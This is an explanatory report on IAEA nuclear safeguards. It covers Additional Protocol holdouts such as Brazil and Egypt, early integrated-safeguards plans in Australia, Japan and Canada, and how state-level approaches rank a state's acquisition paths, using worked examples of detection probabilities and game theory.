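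Brazil is the most prominent state to have declined an AP. Its National Defence Strategy of 2008 ruled out adding to its NPT duties until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Brazilian officials have also wanted to protect their centrifuge designs, and they point out that Brazil and Argentina already inspect each other through a joint agency. Argentina had no AP as of May 2023, according to the IAEA status list *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols*. Egypt objects to taking on more duties while Israel remains outside the NPT with nuclear plants that no inspector may visit. Algeria signed an AP in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. Iran signed one in 2003, though it has applied it only for limited periods.

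Supporters of the AP have a good answer on commercial secrets, because managed access exists to protect them and Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which all have enrichment industries, have APs in force. The joint Brazilian and Argentine agency is a stronger argument against requiring an AP, because each country has a neighbour with a reason to look closely. But the agency's inspectors mainly check declared material, while the AP was written to help find undeclared material and activities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states, nevertheless accepted the arrangement in 2011. Its rules for enrichment and reprocessing technology made an AP a condition of supply but allowed a regional accounting arrangement in its place for the time being.

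The objection about disarmament is harder to answer. An AP imposes new reporting and access duties, which the nuclear-weapon states accept on easier terms, although supporters can say that it only checks a promise already made because it does not restrict what a state may do with nuclear energy. The American AP has a national security exclusion that lets the United States withhold access to activities of direct national security significance. Non-nuclear-weapon states have no such exclusion. *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses after that year's Review Conference. Refusing an AP, though, puts little pressure on the nuclear-weapon states, and the assurance lost is mostly that of the refusing state's neighbours.

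## The first country-specific inspection plans, 2001 to 2011

In January 2001 the IAEA began to inspect Australia under a plan written for that country alone. The IAEA had already drawn the broader conclusion for Australia, so it was confident that the country had no hidden plant that could turn diverted material into a weapon, and it reasoned that it could check the declared material less often. It called this combination of checks integrated safeguards, and by 2014 it had such plans for 53 states.

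### Australia, the first case

Australia's Additional Protocol was the first to enter into force, in December 1997, and inspectors spent three yearly cycles testing its declarations. The main site, Lucas Heights near Sydney, had a 10-megawatt research reactor and a large stock of spent highly enriched fuel. The Safeguards Criteria set a three-month goal for that fuel, so inspectors came four times a year. According to *Integrated Safeguards in Australia* (2001), an article in the annual report of the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), the new plan extended the interval to twelve months. One yearly check of the whole inventory and an average of one unannounced inspection a year replaced the four visits. Five or six complementary accesses a year continued.

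The number of unannounced visits per year was an average, so an operator could never assume that the year's inspection was over. Suppose the IAEA picks the days at random, at an average rate of one visit a year. An operator who removes fuel and returns it t years later has a 1 − e^(−t) chance of being inspected in the meantime, which is about 15% for two months and 39% for six months. Under the old calendar, leaving aside cameras and seals, an operator who knew the dates could have removed fuel for two months without being caught, but inspectors would have been certain to notice a six-month absence. Random visits therefore made short absences more likely to be detected and long ones less likely.

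In June 2001, three Australian safeguards officials, Carlson, Bragin and Leslie, forecast in *Integrated Safeguards* that inspection effort in Australia would fall from 18 to 10 person-days a year, or by about 45%. They assumed that the IAEA would not have to send extra inspectors to watch fuel arrive and leave. Australia was proposing a remote monitoring system to cover those transfers, and the two sides were still discussing it. The IAEA had become cautious about the reliability and cost of remote monitoring and had not included it in the plan. Since the expected saving was only eight person-days, Australia was mainly useful as a trial.

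The IAEA agreed to give three hours' notice of an unannounced inspection, normally at 7 a.m. for a 10 a.m. start. That gave national inspectors time to travel the 275 km from Canberra to Lucas Heights, and the IAEA judged that nobody could conceal undeclared work there in that time. If the national inspectors were late, the inspection could start without them.

In return, the operator had to keep its accounts almost up to the minute, because inspectors could now ask to see them on any day. ASNO acknowledged that the IAEA had in effect moved some of the verification work to the national system. Part of the 45% therefore came from moving work to Australia, and the forecast did not count the operator's extra hours.

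### Why fewer checks could be enough

The old three-month goal for spent fuel allowed for the possibility that a state had hidden plants ready to process the plutonium. According to *Integrated Safeguards*, a 2001 paper by Cooley of the IAEA's safeguards department, the goal also assumed that the state had tested these plants and built the rest of the weapon. If the IAEA is confident that no such plants exist, a state that diverts spent fuel still has to build them, which takes much longer than three months.

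Under this argument, the two kinds of check are partly redundant, because a state that diverts spent fuel succeeds only if inspectors miss both the diversion and the hidden plant. Suppose the checks are independent and lighter checks raise the chance of missing the diversion from 10% under the old rules to 50%. The chance of missing both is still at most 10% if the chance of missing the plant is at most 20%, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

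The IAEA could not do this calculation for a real country, because it had no measured probability of finding a hidden plant. The two probabilities may not be independent either, since a government skilled at concealing a plant may also be good at concealing a diversion. The technical case for relaxing the rules therefore depended on how good the IAEA's state evaluations were. Cooley also gave cost as an important reason for the longer interval.

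One of Cooley's design principles was that inspectors still had to be able to re-establish the inventory of nuclear material within the old time limits and to the standard of the Safeguards Criteria. If doubts arose about a state, they could return to the earlier level of checking without having lost track of the material.

### What the IAEA relaxed and what it added

The changes were largest for material that needs the most processing before anyone can use it in a bomb. Mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium, falls in between, because a state would have to separate the plutonium again but would not need to handle intensely radioactive spent fuel.

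| Material or plant | Safeguards Criteria | Integrated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel | Three-month goal | One-year goal |
| Fresh MOX fuel at a reactor | One-month goal | Three-month goal, as proposed in 2001 |
| Plutonium at a MOX fuel factory | One-month goal | No change |
| Light-water reactor without MOX | Quarterly visits and permanent cameras | Yearly inventory check, cameras during refuelling, a seal on the core between refuellings, random visits |

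The entry for MOX factories comes from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), which operates such a plant. JAEA explained that the IAEA had not relaxed the goal because plutonium is direct-use material and few such factories exist.

Unpredictable inspections made up for some of the lost frequency. For an unannounced visit, the IAEA must be able to arrive at any time, start work promptly and make its travel arrangements without the state's knowledge. A visa requirement, for example, can give a government weeks of warning. Cooley accepted that some states or plants could not meet these conditions, and the IAEA prepared alternatives for them.

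Operators of plants that handle loose material also began to send "mailbox" declarations. An operator reports each movement of material electronically, and the system stamps the time and prevents later changes. If a fuel factory receives 40 containers of uranium a year, one of them falsely declared, inspectors who arrive on random days and check 10 against the mailbox have a one-in-four chance of picking the false one. If inspections followed a fixed calendar, the operator could bring that container in between visits and mix its contents into the process before anyone measured them. The method works only if the operator leaves each container untouched for an agreed time, which takes up storage space and may delay production.

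Remote monitoring sends readings from cameras and radiation detectors to the IAEA between visits. At the end of 2013 the IAEA had 278 such systems at 123 facilities in 22 states, according to its 2014 document. It also ran short-notice random inspections at 46 facilities in 13 states and had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states. Some of the states with remote monitoring were nuclear-weapon states with voluntary offer agreements, so its use was not limited to states with the broader conclusion. Remote monitoring shifted work from inspectors in the field to analysts in Vienna and required buying and maintaining equipment.

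### The framework of 2002

The IAEA presented the general scheme to its Board of Governors in March 2002, more than a year after Australia's plan had started. The document, *The Conceptual Framework for Integrated Safeguards* (GOV/2002/8), combined an overall objective, basic principles for every country, model approaches for each type of plant and guidance for inspectors. In a background note on the meeting, the IAEA described the framework as a new approach to implementation, not a new safeguards system. It listed technical features that could make plans differ between states, such as the types of plant, the state's future plans for its fuel cycle and whether it had its own inspectorate.

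It is unclear whether the Board approved the framework, although the note's title refers to its "approval". In its annual report for 2002, the IAEA wrote that the Board approved several safeguards agreements and protocols but only "considered" the work on the framework. The difference matters because the new system changed how often the IAEA inspected states without changing any of their agreements.

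One basic principle was non-discrimination, which Cooley defined as pursuing the same technical objectives in all states with comparable obligations, though the measures could differ. In practice, the early plans were not closely tailored to each state. Bytchkov and Cooley describe the first version as Additional Protocol procedures added to the existing facility-level checks, with an adjusted form of the Safeguards Criteria still determining most of the work at declared plants. The IAEA did not yet derive its objectives for each state from acquisition path analysis, which lists the plausible routes to weapons-usable material. Similar reactors in two states with the broader conclusion would therefore have received similar inspections. The main difference was between states with that conclusion and states without it.

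The Board had asked for the reforms to be cost-neutral, but the Additional Protocol raised costs at first because evaluating whole states took many staff. The IAEA expected savings on inspections to cover only part of the increase. The Director General told the March meeting that effectiveness had to come before cost. Few savings were possible yet, either. In a September 2002 statement published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, he reported that only 28 states had an Additional Protocol in force.

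### A plutonium complex in Japan

Japan had far more to gain than Australia because its large fuel cycle included plants for separating plutonium and making it into fuel, the kind of plant the IAEA inspects most heavily. Integrated safeguards started in Japan in September 2004 and reached the plutonium complex at Tokai in August 2008, according to *Operator's Contribution on the Improvement of RII Scheme against the Process Operation* (Ishiyama, Mukai and colleagues, 2016).

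The Tokai site, which inspectors call JNC-1, included a reprocessing plant, a plant that converted plutonium solution into MOX powder and a factory that made the powder into fuel. Japan and the IAEA chose it because it took up so many inspection days. The one-month goal for its plutonium remained in place, so they could save inspection days only by inspecting differently. *The site approach*, by Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues, describes how the new system worked after the IAEA began a three-year trial in 2008.

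The inspectorates divided the site into sectors, each covering one form of material wherever it was on the site. One sector, for example, included the plutonium solution in both the reprocessing plant's product tanks and the conversion plant's feed tanks. Instruments at almost every sector boundary measured the material that crossed it and sent the readings to IAEA offices on the site and in Tokyo. Resident inspectors covered other flows, and random checks covered small transfers. The operators reported their stocks and movements every week or month, so inspectors could recalculate the balance of each sector many times a year.

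Suppose inspectors verified 100 kg of plutonium in a sector, and instruments have since recorded 20 kg entering and 15 kg leaving. The sector should hold 105 kg. If someone has taken 8 kg and the operator reports 97 kg, comparing the two figures reveals the loss at once. If the operator falsely reports 105 kg, the figures agree, and only a measurement inside the sector can reveal the loss.

Random inspections were meant to cover that second case. The IAEA planned 30 to 36 a year and chose both the time and the sector. The operator had about two hours to prepare and then had to hand over detailed records of the sector's contents. Inspectors selected items at random, measured them and took samples. The short notice also made it harder to move plutonium between plants so that inspectors would count it twice.

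Kikuchi and colleagues report that person-days of inspection by Japan's national inspectors fell by about 30% at the site. They inferred a similar cut for the IAEA because the two inspectorates worked together, but they gave no separate count. The 30% figure does not account for the two national inspectors who had to remain on standby for the random visits, or for operators having to supply data far more often. A Japanese laboratory analysed all the samples and shared the results, so the IAEA could ship fewer samples to its own laboratories. This saved money but made the IAEA depend more on measurements by the state it was inspecting.

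The Japanese authors thought the approach could extend to other Japanese sites and to simpler plants, such as light-water reactors and factories for low-enriched fuel. But they argued that random visits alone, without advanced instruments and very open accounts, could hardly provide enough assurance at a large plutonium plant. They did not settle how to show that random checks of the stock in each sector reached the required probability of detection. A country without Japan's equipment and staff could have received the broader conclusion without qualifying for the same reduction.

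### Reactors in Canada

Canada's power reactors posed a different problem. They refuel continually while running, so inspectors cannot simply seal the core between refuellings. For reactors of this type, Cooley described a system of automatic counters that record fuel leaving the core, with cameras and seals at the storage ponds. When operators move older spent fuel into dry storage, where it is hard to measure again, they declare the transfers in detail and inspectors verify some of them without warning.

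Canada took longer than Australia to get a plan. Burton (2014), an adviser at the Canadian nuclear regulator, writes in *A Canadian Perspective on the IAEA's State-level Concept* that the IAEA made 57 complementary accesses in Canada between 2000 and 2005 and worked through a long list of questions before drawing the broader conclusion. According to Burton, Canadian operators supported the plan that followed in 2005 by accepting random and unannounced inspections and remote monitoring, and by sending data directly from their plants to the IAEA's mailbox. The government gave inspectors multiple-entry visas.

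The IAEA's effort in Canada fell significantly but remained its third largest in any state, according to *Canada's safeguards readiness for small modular and advanced reactors* (2024). In 2013 Canada accounted for more than 6% of the IAEA's inspection person-days. Canada's good standing reduced the work at each plant, but the total still depended mostly on the number of plants and the amount of fuel. A later revision of the plan brought back yearly inventory checks, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, and *Regulatory Framework for Safeguards in Canada* links the revision to an increase in IAEA activities at Canadian facilities.

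### The budget comparison of 2014

By 2014, 53 states had plans. They ranged from Japan, Germany and South Korea to Monaco, Palau and the Holy See, which have little or no nuclear industry. They included Libya, which had given up a secret weapons programme in 2003, so a past breach did not permanently exclude a state. In its 2014 document, the IAEA argued that the plans had made safeguards more efficient, and compared these states with two other groups. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the IAEA's figures.

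| States in 2014 | Number | Share of safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget | Budget share per state | Budget share per 1% of material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated safeguards | 53 | 75% | about 50% | 0.94% | 0.67% |
| CSA and AP, no broader conclusion | 54 | 2% | 8% | 0.15% | 4% |
| CSA only | 55 | 2% | over 20% | over 0.36% | over 10% |

States with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement cost at least fifteen times as much to inspect per unit of nuclear material as states under integrated safeguards, but less than half as much per state. The IAEA has to pay for some things in every state, such as an evaluation team, travel and a yearly report, however little material the state has. A group with many small programmes will therefore look expensive per kilogram even if the IAEA wastes nothing.

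A rough model with these fixed costs reproduces the IAEA's figures without assuming that the plans saved anything. In the model, each state costs 0.13% of the budget and each 1% of the world's safeguarded material costs another 0.58%, with no discount for any state. This gives about 50% of the budget for the states under integrated safeguards and 8% for the middle group. Two assumed costs can always be made to fit two totals, so the match does not prove that the plans saved nothing, but the comparison also cannot show that they saved anything.

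The same model predicts about 8% for the states with only a comprehensive agreement, but the actual figure was over 20%. Integrated safeguards cannot explain that gap, because the middle group did not have them either. The make-up of the groups is a more likely explanation, since the states without an Additional Protocol in force included Iran, with its enrichment plants and unresolved questions about past work, as well as Brazil and Argentina. A few demanding states can take up a large share of the budget while holding little of the world's nuclear material, most of which is in large civil power programmes.

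Comparing the same country before and after its plan gives better evidence of savings. The Australian and Japanese figures are of this kind, and they suggest cuts of 30% to 45% in inspection days at particular sites, although one was a forecast and the other counted national inspectors.

### Losing the broader conclusion

Lighter inspections depended on the broader conclusion, so the IAEA needed a rule for a state that lost it. Cooley wrote that the IAEA would have to take corrective action, which could include restoring the traditional level of inspection while continuing to use the Additional Protocol. For Australia, that would have meant going back to four inspections a year. The rule let the IAEA decide how far to go, since the right response depends on why it could no longer draw the conclusion.

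Ukraine, one of the 53 states, shows why that discretion matters. It lost the conclusion because of the war. Returning to quarterly visits makes sense for a state whose conduct is in doubt, but inspectors cannot keep a stricter schedule at sites they cannot reach.

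## How a state-level safeguards approach is built

The plans of the 2000s started from the Safeguards Criteria and relaxed them for states with the broader conclusion. In August 2013 and August 2014 the Director General described to the Board of Governors a procedure that starts instead from the ways a particular state could obtain material for a bomb. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), document GOV/2013/38, covers only states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA). Governments asked for more detail, so the Secretariat held six technical meetings and issued a longer supplementary document, GOV/2014/41. It extends the procedure to every type of agreement.

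### The concept and the document

The state-level concept (SLC), as distinct from a state-level approach, is the general idea of planning safeguards for a state as a whole, within its agreement. The Board first saw the term in the annual safeguards report for 2004.

A state-level safeguards approach (SLA) is a document that applies the state-level concept to one state. It sets out what inspectors should be able to detect there and the measures they can use, both in the field and at headquarters. The concept covers every state with a safeguards agreement, but in 2014 only the 53 states under integrated safeguards had an SLA. The IAEA was rewriting those SLAs and planned to prepare them for all the other states over time.

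The group that evaluates a state also drafts its SLA, and a committee of the safeguards department reviews the draft. The SLA is an internal IAEA document, but the Secretariat discusses the relevant parts with the state and consults it before changing what inspectors do in the field. An SLA can only change how often and how intensively inspectors use the measures already in the state's agreement and in its Additional Protocol (AP), if it has one.

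### Objectives set by the agreement

Work on a state-level approach (SLA) begins with the generic objectives, which follow from the type of safeguards agreement and are the same for every state with that type.

| Agreement | What the IAEA seeks to detect |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared sites; undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state |
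| Item-specific | Diversion of the material under safeguards; misuse of the plants and other items under safeguards |
| Voluntary offer | Withdrawal of material from the selected facilities, except as the agreement allows |

An AP gives inspectors more ways to pursue the last of the three objectives for CSA states, the search for undeclared nuclear activities, but it adds no objective.

### Acquisition path analysis

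For a CSA state, the Secretariat next works out how the state could obtain material suitable for a bomb. This acquisition path analysis breaks each route into the steps the state would have to take. It does not cover designing or assembling a weapon. According to the IAEA, it also involves no judgement about whether the state intends to take any of the routes.

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, describe the analysis in more detail. According to Renda, Kim and colleagues, in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, it has four stages. Analysts gather what they know about the state's past, present and planned nuclear activities. They chart the possible paths, assess whether the state could carry out each step, and estimate how long the whole path would take. A path can combine five kinds of step:

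- producing uranium or thorium from the state's own deposits;
- diverting declared material;
- misusing a declared plant;
- running a hidden plant;
- importing material in secret.

Most of the information comes from states. In 2014 the IAEA reported receiving around 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports and 2,100 AP declarations a year, compared with about 150 reports of refused requests to buy nuclear-related goods. To judge what a step would require, analysts use the Physical Model, a set of IAEA documents that describes the technology for each route and its signs. A strong indicator is both necessary and sufficient for an activity, so finding one confirms the activity. A medium indicator is necessary but not sufficient, so finding one does not prove the activity, but if inspectors could be sure that it was absent, they could rule the activity out. Weak indicators are neither necessary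 nor sufficient, and analysts can only weigh them together with other evidence.

A path counts as technically plausible if the state could use it to acquire one significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. The state-level approach (SLA) must include every plausible path, but analysts can leave out the rest.

A research reactor shows how the test works. By a common rule of thumb, a reactor that irradiates uranium makes at most about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of thermal power. A 10-megawatt reactor running 300 days a year could therefore make up to 3 kg a year, and would take about 2.7 years to make one significant quantity, which is 8 kg. A 2-megawatt reactor on the same schedule would take more than 13 years. A path that used only the smaller reactor would fail the test, even if the state could do everything else quickly.

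### From steps to a yearly plan

For each step on a plausible path, the Secretariat sets the technical objective of detecting that step. The Safeguards Criteria listed only inspection tasks, not the objectives behind them. According to the IAEA's 2014 document, inspectors therefore concentrated on completing the tasks. Writing the objectives down lets inspectors choose another method that would detect the same step.

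The Secretariat then ranks the objectives based on the state's technical ability to complete the path, how close the material is to use in a weapon, how many paths the objective covers, and how well the IAEA can address it. The number of paths can matter a great deal at a research reactor, where a state might divert fresh fuel, divert fuel from the core, divert spent fuel, or irradiate undeclared uranium targets. All but the fresh-fuel path need a reprocessing plant, so the search for undeclared reprocessing covers three paths. The IAEA's ability to detect a step may lower an objective's rank, because a hidden workshop can be important but very hard to find. The 2014 document does not explain how analysts should weigh these factors.

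Where possible, the state-level approach (SLA) names more than one measure for each objective so that the Secretariat can compare their costs. *Developing a State-Level Safeguards Approach* (Renis, Radecki and Morizot, 2016), a case study by IAEA staff, explains that performance targets define the goals inspectors must meet. At declared plants, these targets are still expressed as a probability of detecting diversion or misuse within a given time. For undeclared activities, the SLA describes the level of work only in general terms, and a yearly plan gives the details.

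The annual implementation plan turns the state-level approach into a schedule for one state and one calendar year. The Secretariat can revise the plan during the year if it receives new information or has questions after an inspection.

Afterwards the Secretariat evaluates whether inspectors carried out all the planned activities, and whether they did so well enough to attain each objective of the SLA at the planned level. For example, if inspectors make both planned visits to a spent-fuel pond but cloudy water stops them from measuring the fuel, they have not attained the objective, and the Secretariat may have to plan extra work.

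### The six state-specific factors

The SLA draws on six factors specific to the state. In its 2013 report, the IAEA described the second factor as covering the fuel cycle and "related capabilities". In its 2014 report, it narrowed this to "related technical capabilities" and declared the list exhaustive. The table quotes the core of each factor as worded in 2014.

| Factor | Steps it affects | Evidence | Effect on effort |
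|---|---|---|---|
| "type of safeguards agreement in force" and "nature of the safeguards conclusion drawn" | All, from the objectives to the yearly plan | The agreement itself and the IAEA's latest yearly finding | The broader conclusion lowers it |
| "nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities of the State" | Path analysis; setting and ranking technical objectives | Accounting reports, plant designs, AP declarations, other states' export reports, scientific papers | Raises it for some objectives, lowers it for others |
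| "technical capabilities of the State or regional system of accounting" | Carrying out checks and evaluating the results | National inspections and audits, measurement quality, the authority's own instruments | A strong system lowers it; a weak one can raise it |
| "ability of the Agency to implement certain safeguards measures in the State" | Choice of measures; yearly plan | Whether remote monitoring, unannounced visits and mailbox declarations are workable | Lowers field effort where they are; other measures replace them elsewhere |
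| "nature and scope of cooperation between the State and the Agency" | Yearly plan; carrying out checks | Timely and complete reports, access, visas, answers to questions | Good cooperation lowers it; poor cooperation can raise it |
| "Agency's experience in implementing safeguards in the State" | Choice of measures; yearly plan; carrying out and evaluating checks | Power cuts, murky ponds, late shipment of samples, unresolved anomalies, local security | Can lower or raise it |

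The IAEA also counts its own conduct as part of cooperation, including whether it reports inspection results on time and answers a state's questions. According to Cooley and Moran's *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, refusing to conclude an additional protocol (AP) does not count against a state's cooperation, because an AP is voluntary. Cooley, who had described integrated safeguards for the IAEA in 2001, wrote the paper at the Y-12 National Security Complex in the United States.

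A good national accounting system can save IAEA inspectors work but cannot replace them. The IAEA and Euratom already save effort by inspecting together and sharing equipment and training. But a national inspectorate usually belongs to the government, and the IAEA has to assume that the inspectorate would take part if the government diverted material. Cooley and Moran report that the IAEA had not found a way to use national inspection records to save work without making its own checks less effective.

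One argument is that a state's accounting system, its cooperation and the IAEA's experience there should not change the path analysis, the technical objectives or the performance targets. If a state sends late or inaccurate reports, its possible routes to a bomb remain the same, but inspectors may have to examine more records and make more measurements to meet the same target. This partly answers the objection from Russia and others that cooperation and experience were political factors.

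Cooperation can still affect the objectives indirectly. Cooley and Moran write that some states with an AP lack the broader conclusion because the IAEA found their cooperation deficient in important areas. The broader conclusion is part of the agreement-and-conclusion factor, which influences how the Secretariat ranks objectives. Poor cooperation can therefore keep a state from getting the lighter checks that come with the conclusion, even though cooperation is not an input to the path analysis.

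### A worked example

The IAEA's 2014 document illustrates path analysis with a state that has declared a research reactor and a uranium conversion plant, which purifies uranium and changes its chemical form. In one route to plutonium, the state diverts uranium from the conversion plant and makes it into targets in a hidden workshop. It then irradiates the targets in the declared reactor, where some of the uranium turns into plutonium, and separates the plutonium in secret.

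The IAEA's example stops at the technical objectives. The measures in the table come from the agency's other examples and from the powers that agreements give inspectors.

| Step | Technical objective | Generic objective | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert uranium from the conversion plant | Detect diversion of declared uranium | Detect diversion of declared material | Material accountancy, random inspections, mailbox declarations |
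| Make targets in a hidden workshop | Detect undeclared target manufacture | Detect undeclared material or activities | Publications, trade data, satellite images; complementary access under an AP |
| Irradiate the targets in the reactor | Detect misuse of the reactor | Detect undeclared production at declared sites | Inspections, design checks, cameras, operating records |
| Separate the plutonium | Detect undeclared reprocessing | Detect undeclared material or activities | Publications on research, environmental samples; complementary access under an AP |

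The state has to complete all four steps without detection. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting the diversion, a 50% chance of detecting the misuse of the reactor and a 20% chance of detecting each hidden step. If these chances are independent, the state's chance of escaping detection is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 16%. If inspectors stopped checking the conversion plant, the state's chance would double to 32%. A calculation like this would let the Secretariat decide where an extra day of inspection would raise the chance of detection the most, but the 20% figures are guesses.

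### The same reactor in a second state

This comparison adds some details to the IAEA's example. Country A has the conversion plant, a 10-megawatt research reactor and a laboratory with hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material by remote control. Country B has an identical reactor but buys its fuel abroad. It has no conversion plant, no hot cells and no experience of reprocessing. But its engineering companies make precision machinery and could build gas centrifuges for enriching uranium.

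The analysis begins by estimating how long a path to plutonium would take. Suppose Country A could make its targets in half a year, irradiate them for 2.7 years and separate the plutonium in another half year, adapting its hot cells while the reactor runs. The path would take 3.7 years and is plausible.

Country B first has to import uranium in secret and learn to make targets, which might take 1.5 years. Irradiation would end after 4.2 years. If the country had built a reprocessing plant by then, separation would end after 4.7 years. The path is just plausible if analysts expect the plant to take four years, but if they expect five, the path takes 5.5 years and they exclude it from the analysis.

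| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium for targets | From its own conversion plant: accountancy and inspections there | From abroad: other states' export reports and trade data |
| Misuse of the reactor | High priority | Lower priority, or none if the path is not plausible |
| Reprocessing | High priority: samples from the hot cells, checks on their design and use | Lower priority: watch for research, purchases and new construction |
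| Enrichment | Low priority | High priority: uranium hexafluoride and centrifuge manufacture |

The last row follows an example from Cooley and Moran. Centrifuges enrich uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, so the IAEA might give higher priority to detecting production or import of this gas in a state that can build a centrifuge plant. It could therefore watch the trade of a country with good machine shops and a modest nuclear programme more closely than that of a country with more nuclear plants.

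The IAEA would still have questions about plutonium in Country B. In its 2013 report, it treats the diversion of spent fuel to a hidden reprocessing plant as a plausible path for a state that has only a reactor. It suggests complementary access, environmental sampling at research institutions and a review of the state's research. Spent fuel already contains plutonium, so a state on that path would not need time to make and irradiate targets.

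The two plans differ for technical reasons, most of which an outsider with the same information could check. The weak point is the estimate that Country B needs four or five years to build a reprocessing plant, because whether the target path counts depends on that figure.

### What changes with the type of agreement

Technical differences between Country A and Country B do not always change what inspectors do at the reactor. How much they change inspections depends on each state's safeguards agreement and on whether the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for that state.

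| State | Checks at declared sites | Search for undeclared activities |
|---|---|---|
| CSA only | Mainly the Safeguards Criteria | CSA measures, all available information, requests for clarification |
| CSA and AP, no broader conclusion | Mainly the Safeguards Criteria | The same, with AP declarations and complementary access |
| CSA, AP and broader conclusion | Ranked technical objectives | The same, with priorities set by the ranking |
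| Nuclear-weapon state | Approaches for each selected facility, partly using the Criteria | None as an objective of the agreement |

For a state without the broader conclusion, the yearly plan must pursue every technical objective on every plausible path. According to the IAEA's 2013 report, the inspection effort at declared sites in a CSA-only state should not normally change from year to year. For a state with an AP, the IAEA does a great deal of extra evaluation while it works towards drawing the broader conclusion for the first time. Any savings from an SLA for such a state are therefore likely to be small.

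For states with the broader conclusion, the yearly plan can cover some objectives on some paths and leave the rest for another year. Material that a state could use directly in a bomb still has the highest priority. The Criteria no longer determine the amount of inspection, though they still guide some tasks, such as checking the inventory of a light-water reactor. In 2013 the IAEA expected field effort in these states to fall below the level in their original integrated-safeguards plans.

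If Country A and Country B each had only a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA), their identical reactors would receive much the same inspections, and their plans would differ mostly in the analysis done at headquarters. If both had the broader conclusion, inspectors could visit Country B's reactor less often, because misusing it is a less promising route to a weapon there. Most of the tailoring at declared plants therefore happens in states that have already received the IAEA's most favourable finding.

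The scheme applies only partly to nuclear-weapon states. For them the Secretariat's diversion path analysis covers only the routes by which material could leave the selected facilities. At an enrichment plant, the objectives would be to detect undeclared removal of the natural uranium feed, the enriched product, the depleted tails, or gas from inside the process. The Secretariat does not assess whether the rest of the country could supply a weapons programme, since the state already has one and the agreement allows it. Several of these states have an AP, which the IAEA uses partly to gather information about their dealings with CSA states. Item-specific agreements also call for diversion path analysis, limited to the listed items, and the Criteria remain the main basis for inspections under these agreements.

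### Ranking paths by algorithm

The two reports list considerations for ranking acquisition paths but give no formula. Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015) propose one way to make the ranking systematic in *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept*. Their method combines a network model of the state's capabilities, an algorithm that lists and ranks the plausible paths, and a strategic assessment of what the state and the IAEA might each do. They tested it on a hypothetical state, using a spreadsheet for the factors and a Python program for the paths.

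In a simple version, the algorithm uses a network in which each point is a form of nuclear material, such as natural uranium or separated plutonium, and each link is a process that turns one form into another. If analysts score every link, the program can add up the scores along each route and sort the routes by total. It includes routes that an analyst might overlook because they are unfamiliar, and it gives the same result for two states with the same data.

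The order still depends on how the analysts score and weight the links. Suppose path X scores 4 for time and 1 for difficulty, and path Y scores 1 for time and 3 for difficulty. Lower totals mark more attractive paths, so Y ranks first, with 4 points to X's 5. If difficulty counts double, X ranks first, with 6 points to Y's 7. The program would apply either weighting consistently, but the IAEA can't use it to determine which is right.

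The strategic assessment uses game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. For example, a state might value success on path X at 10 and on path Y at 6, lose 10 if inspectors detect it, and get 0 if it complies. Inspectors can cover only one path at a time, and they always detect activity on the path they cover.

Suppose a state would gain 10 by taking path X undetected or 6 by taking path Y undetected, and would lose 10 if detected, while inspectors can cover only one path at a time. If they always cover X, the state can gain 6 by taking Y. If they instead choose at random, covering X 55% of the time and Y 45%, the state's expected payoff is 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 10 = −1 from X and 0.55 × 6 − 0.45 × 10 = −1.2 from Y. The state then does best by complying, and the inspectors have no reason to change. The more attractive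 path gets more attention, but the other must still get enough to deter the state from taking it. If the state lost only 5 when detected, no division of effort would deter it from both paths.

To do this for a real country, analysts would have to put a value on what its government stands to gain and lose. That is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's rule that path analysis makes no judgement about intentions. The IAEA could avoid the problem by using the same values for every state, but the result would describe a standard opponent, not the actual country.

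Niemeyer and colleagues argue that a formal, automatic procedure produces comprehensive and non-discriminatory results. The claim is reasonable if it means the program treats equal inputs equally. But a test on an invented state cannot show that the ranking is accurate, because there is no real history to compare it with. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) call replacing human judgement with algorithms contentious and want evidence on how well the algorithms perform.

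### How far the estimates can be trusted

The time a state would need is much harder to estimate for some steps than for others. Renda and colleagues find diversion the easiest to assess, since the material and the plant already exist and most states with nuclear programmes could move the material. Misuse of a plant is harder, because the estimate depends on how well the state could modify equipment. Hidden plants are the hardest, because the state can choose its process, suppliers and workforce size, and can disguise purchases or stop its scientists from publishing.

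Published assessments differ on what a hidden enrichment plant requires. Renda and colleagues quote one that says all enrichment methods need sophisticated technology in large and expensive plants, and another that says countries with little industry could enrich uranium for weapons in a small centrifuge plant. Depending on which assessment they accept, an analyst could exclude the centrifuge path for Country B or make it the top priority.

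Speed also depends on how hard a government tries. In the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, engineers ran steps in parallel and finished in less than half the time similar work would have taken in peacetime, even though much of the physics was new. Renda and colleagues also cite a study of American intelligence estimates that found analysts could underestimate a foreign programme by as much as five years. The plausibility test also spans five years, so a capability that analysts place just outside the limit may already exist.

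Kim and colleagues conclude that estimates of path time are very uncertain and open to bias, which could make safeguards less effective and less efficient. If analysts underestimate a state's capabilities, they can leave out a real path, and if they overestimate them, inspectors spend days on a path that the state could not complete. To limit bias, the IAEA uses common procedures, training in group analysis and committee review. These should keep standards consistent across country teams, but they do not help if all the teams share a mistaken assumption about how long a centrifuge plant takes to build.

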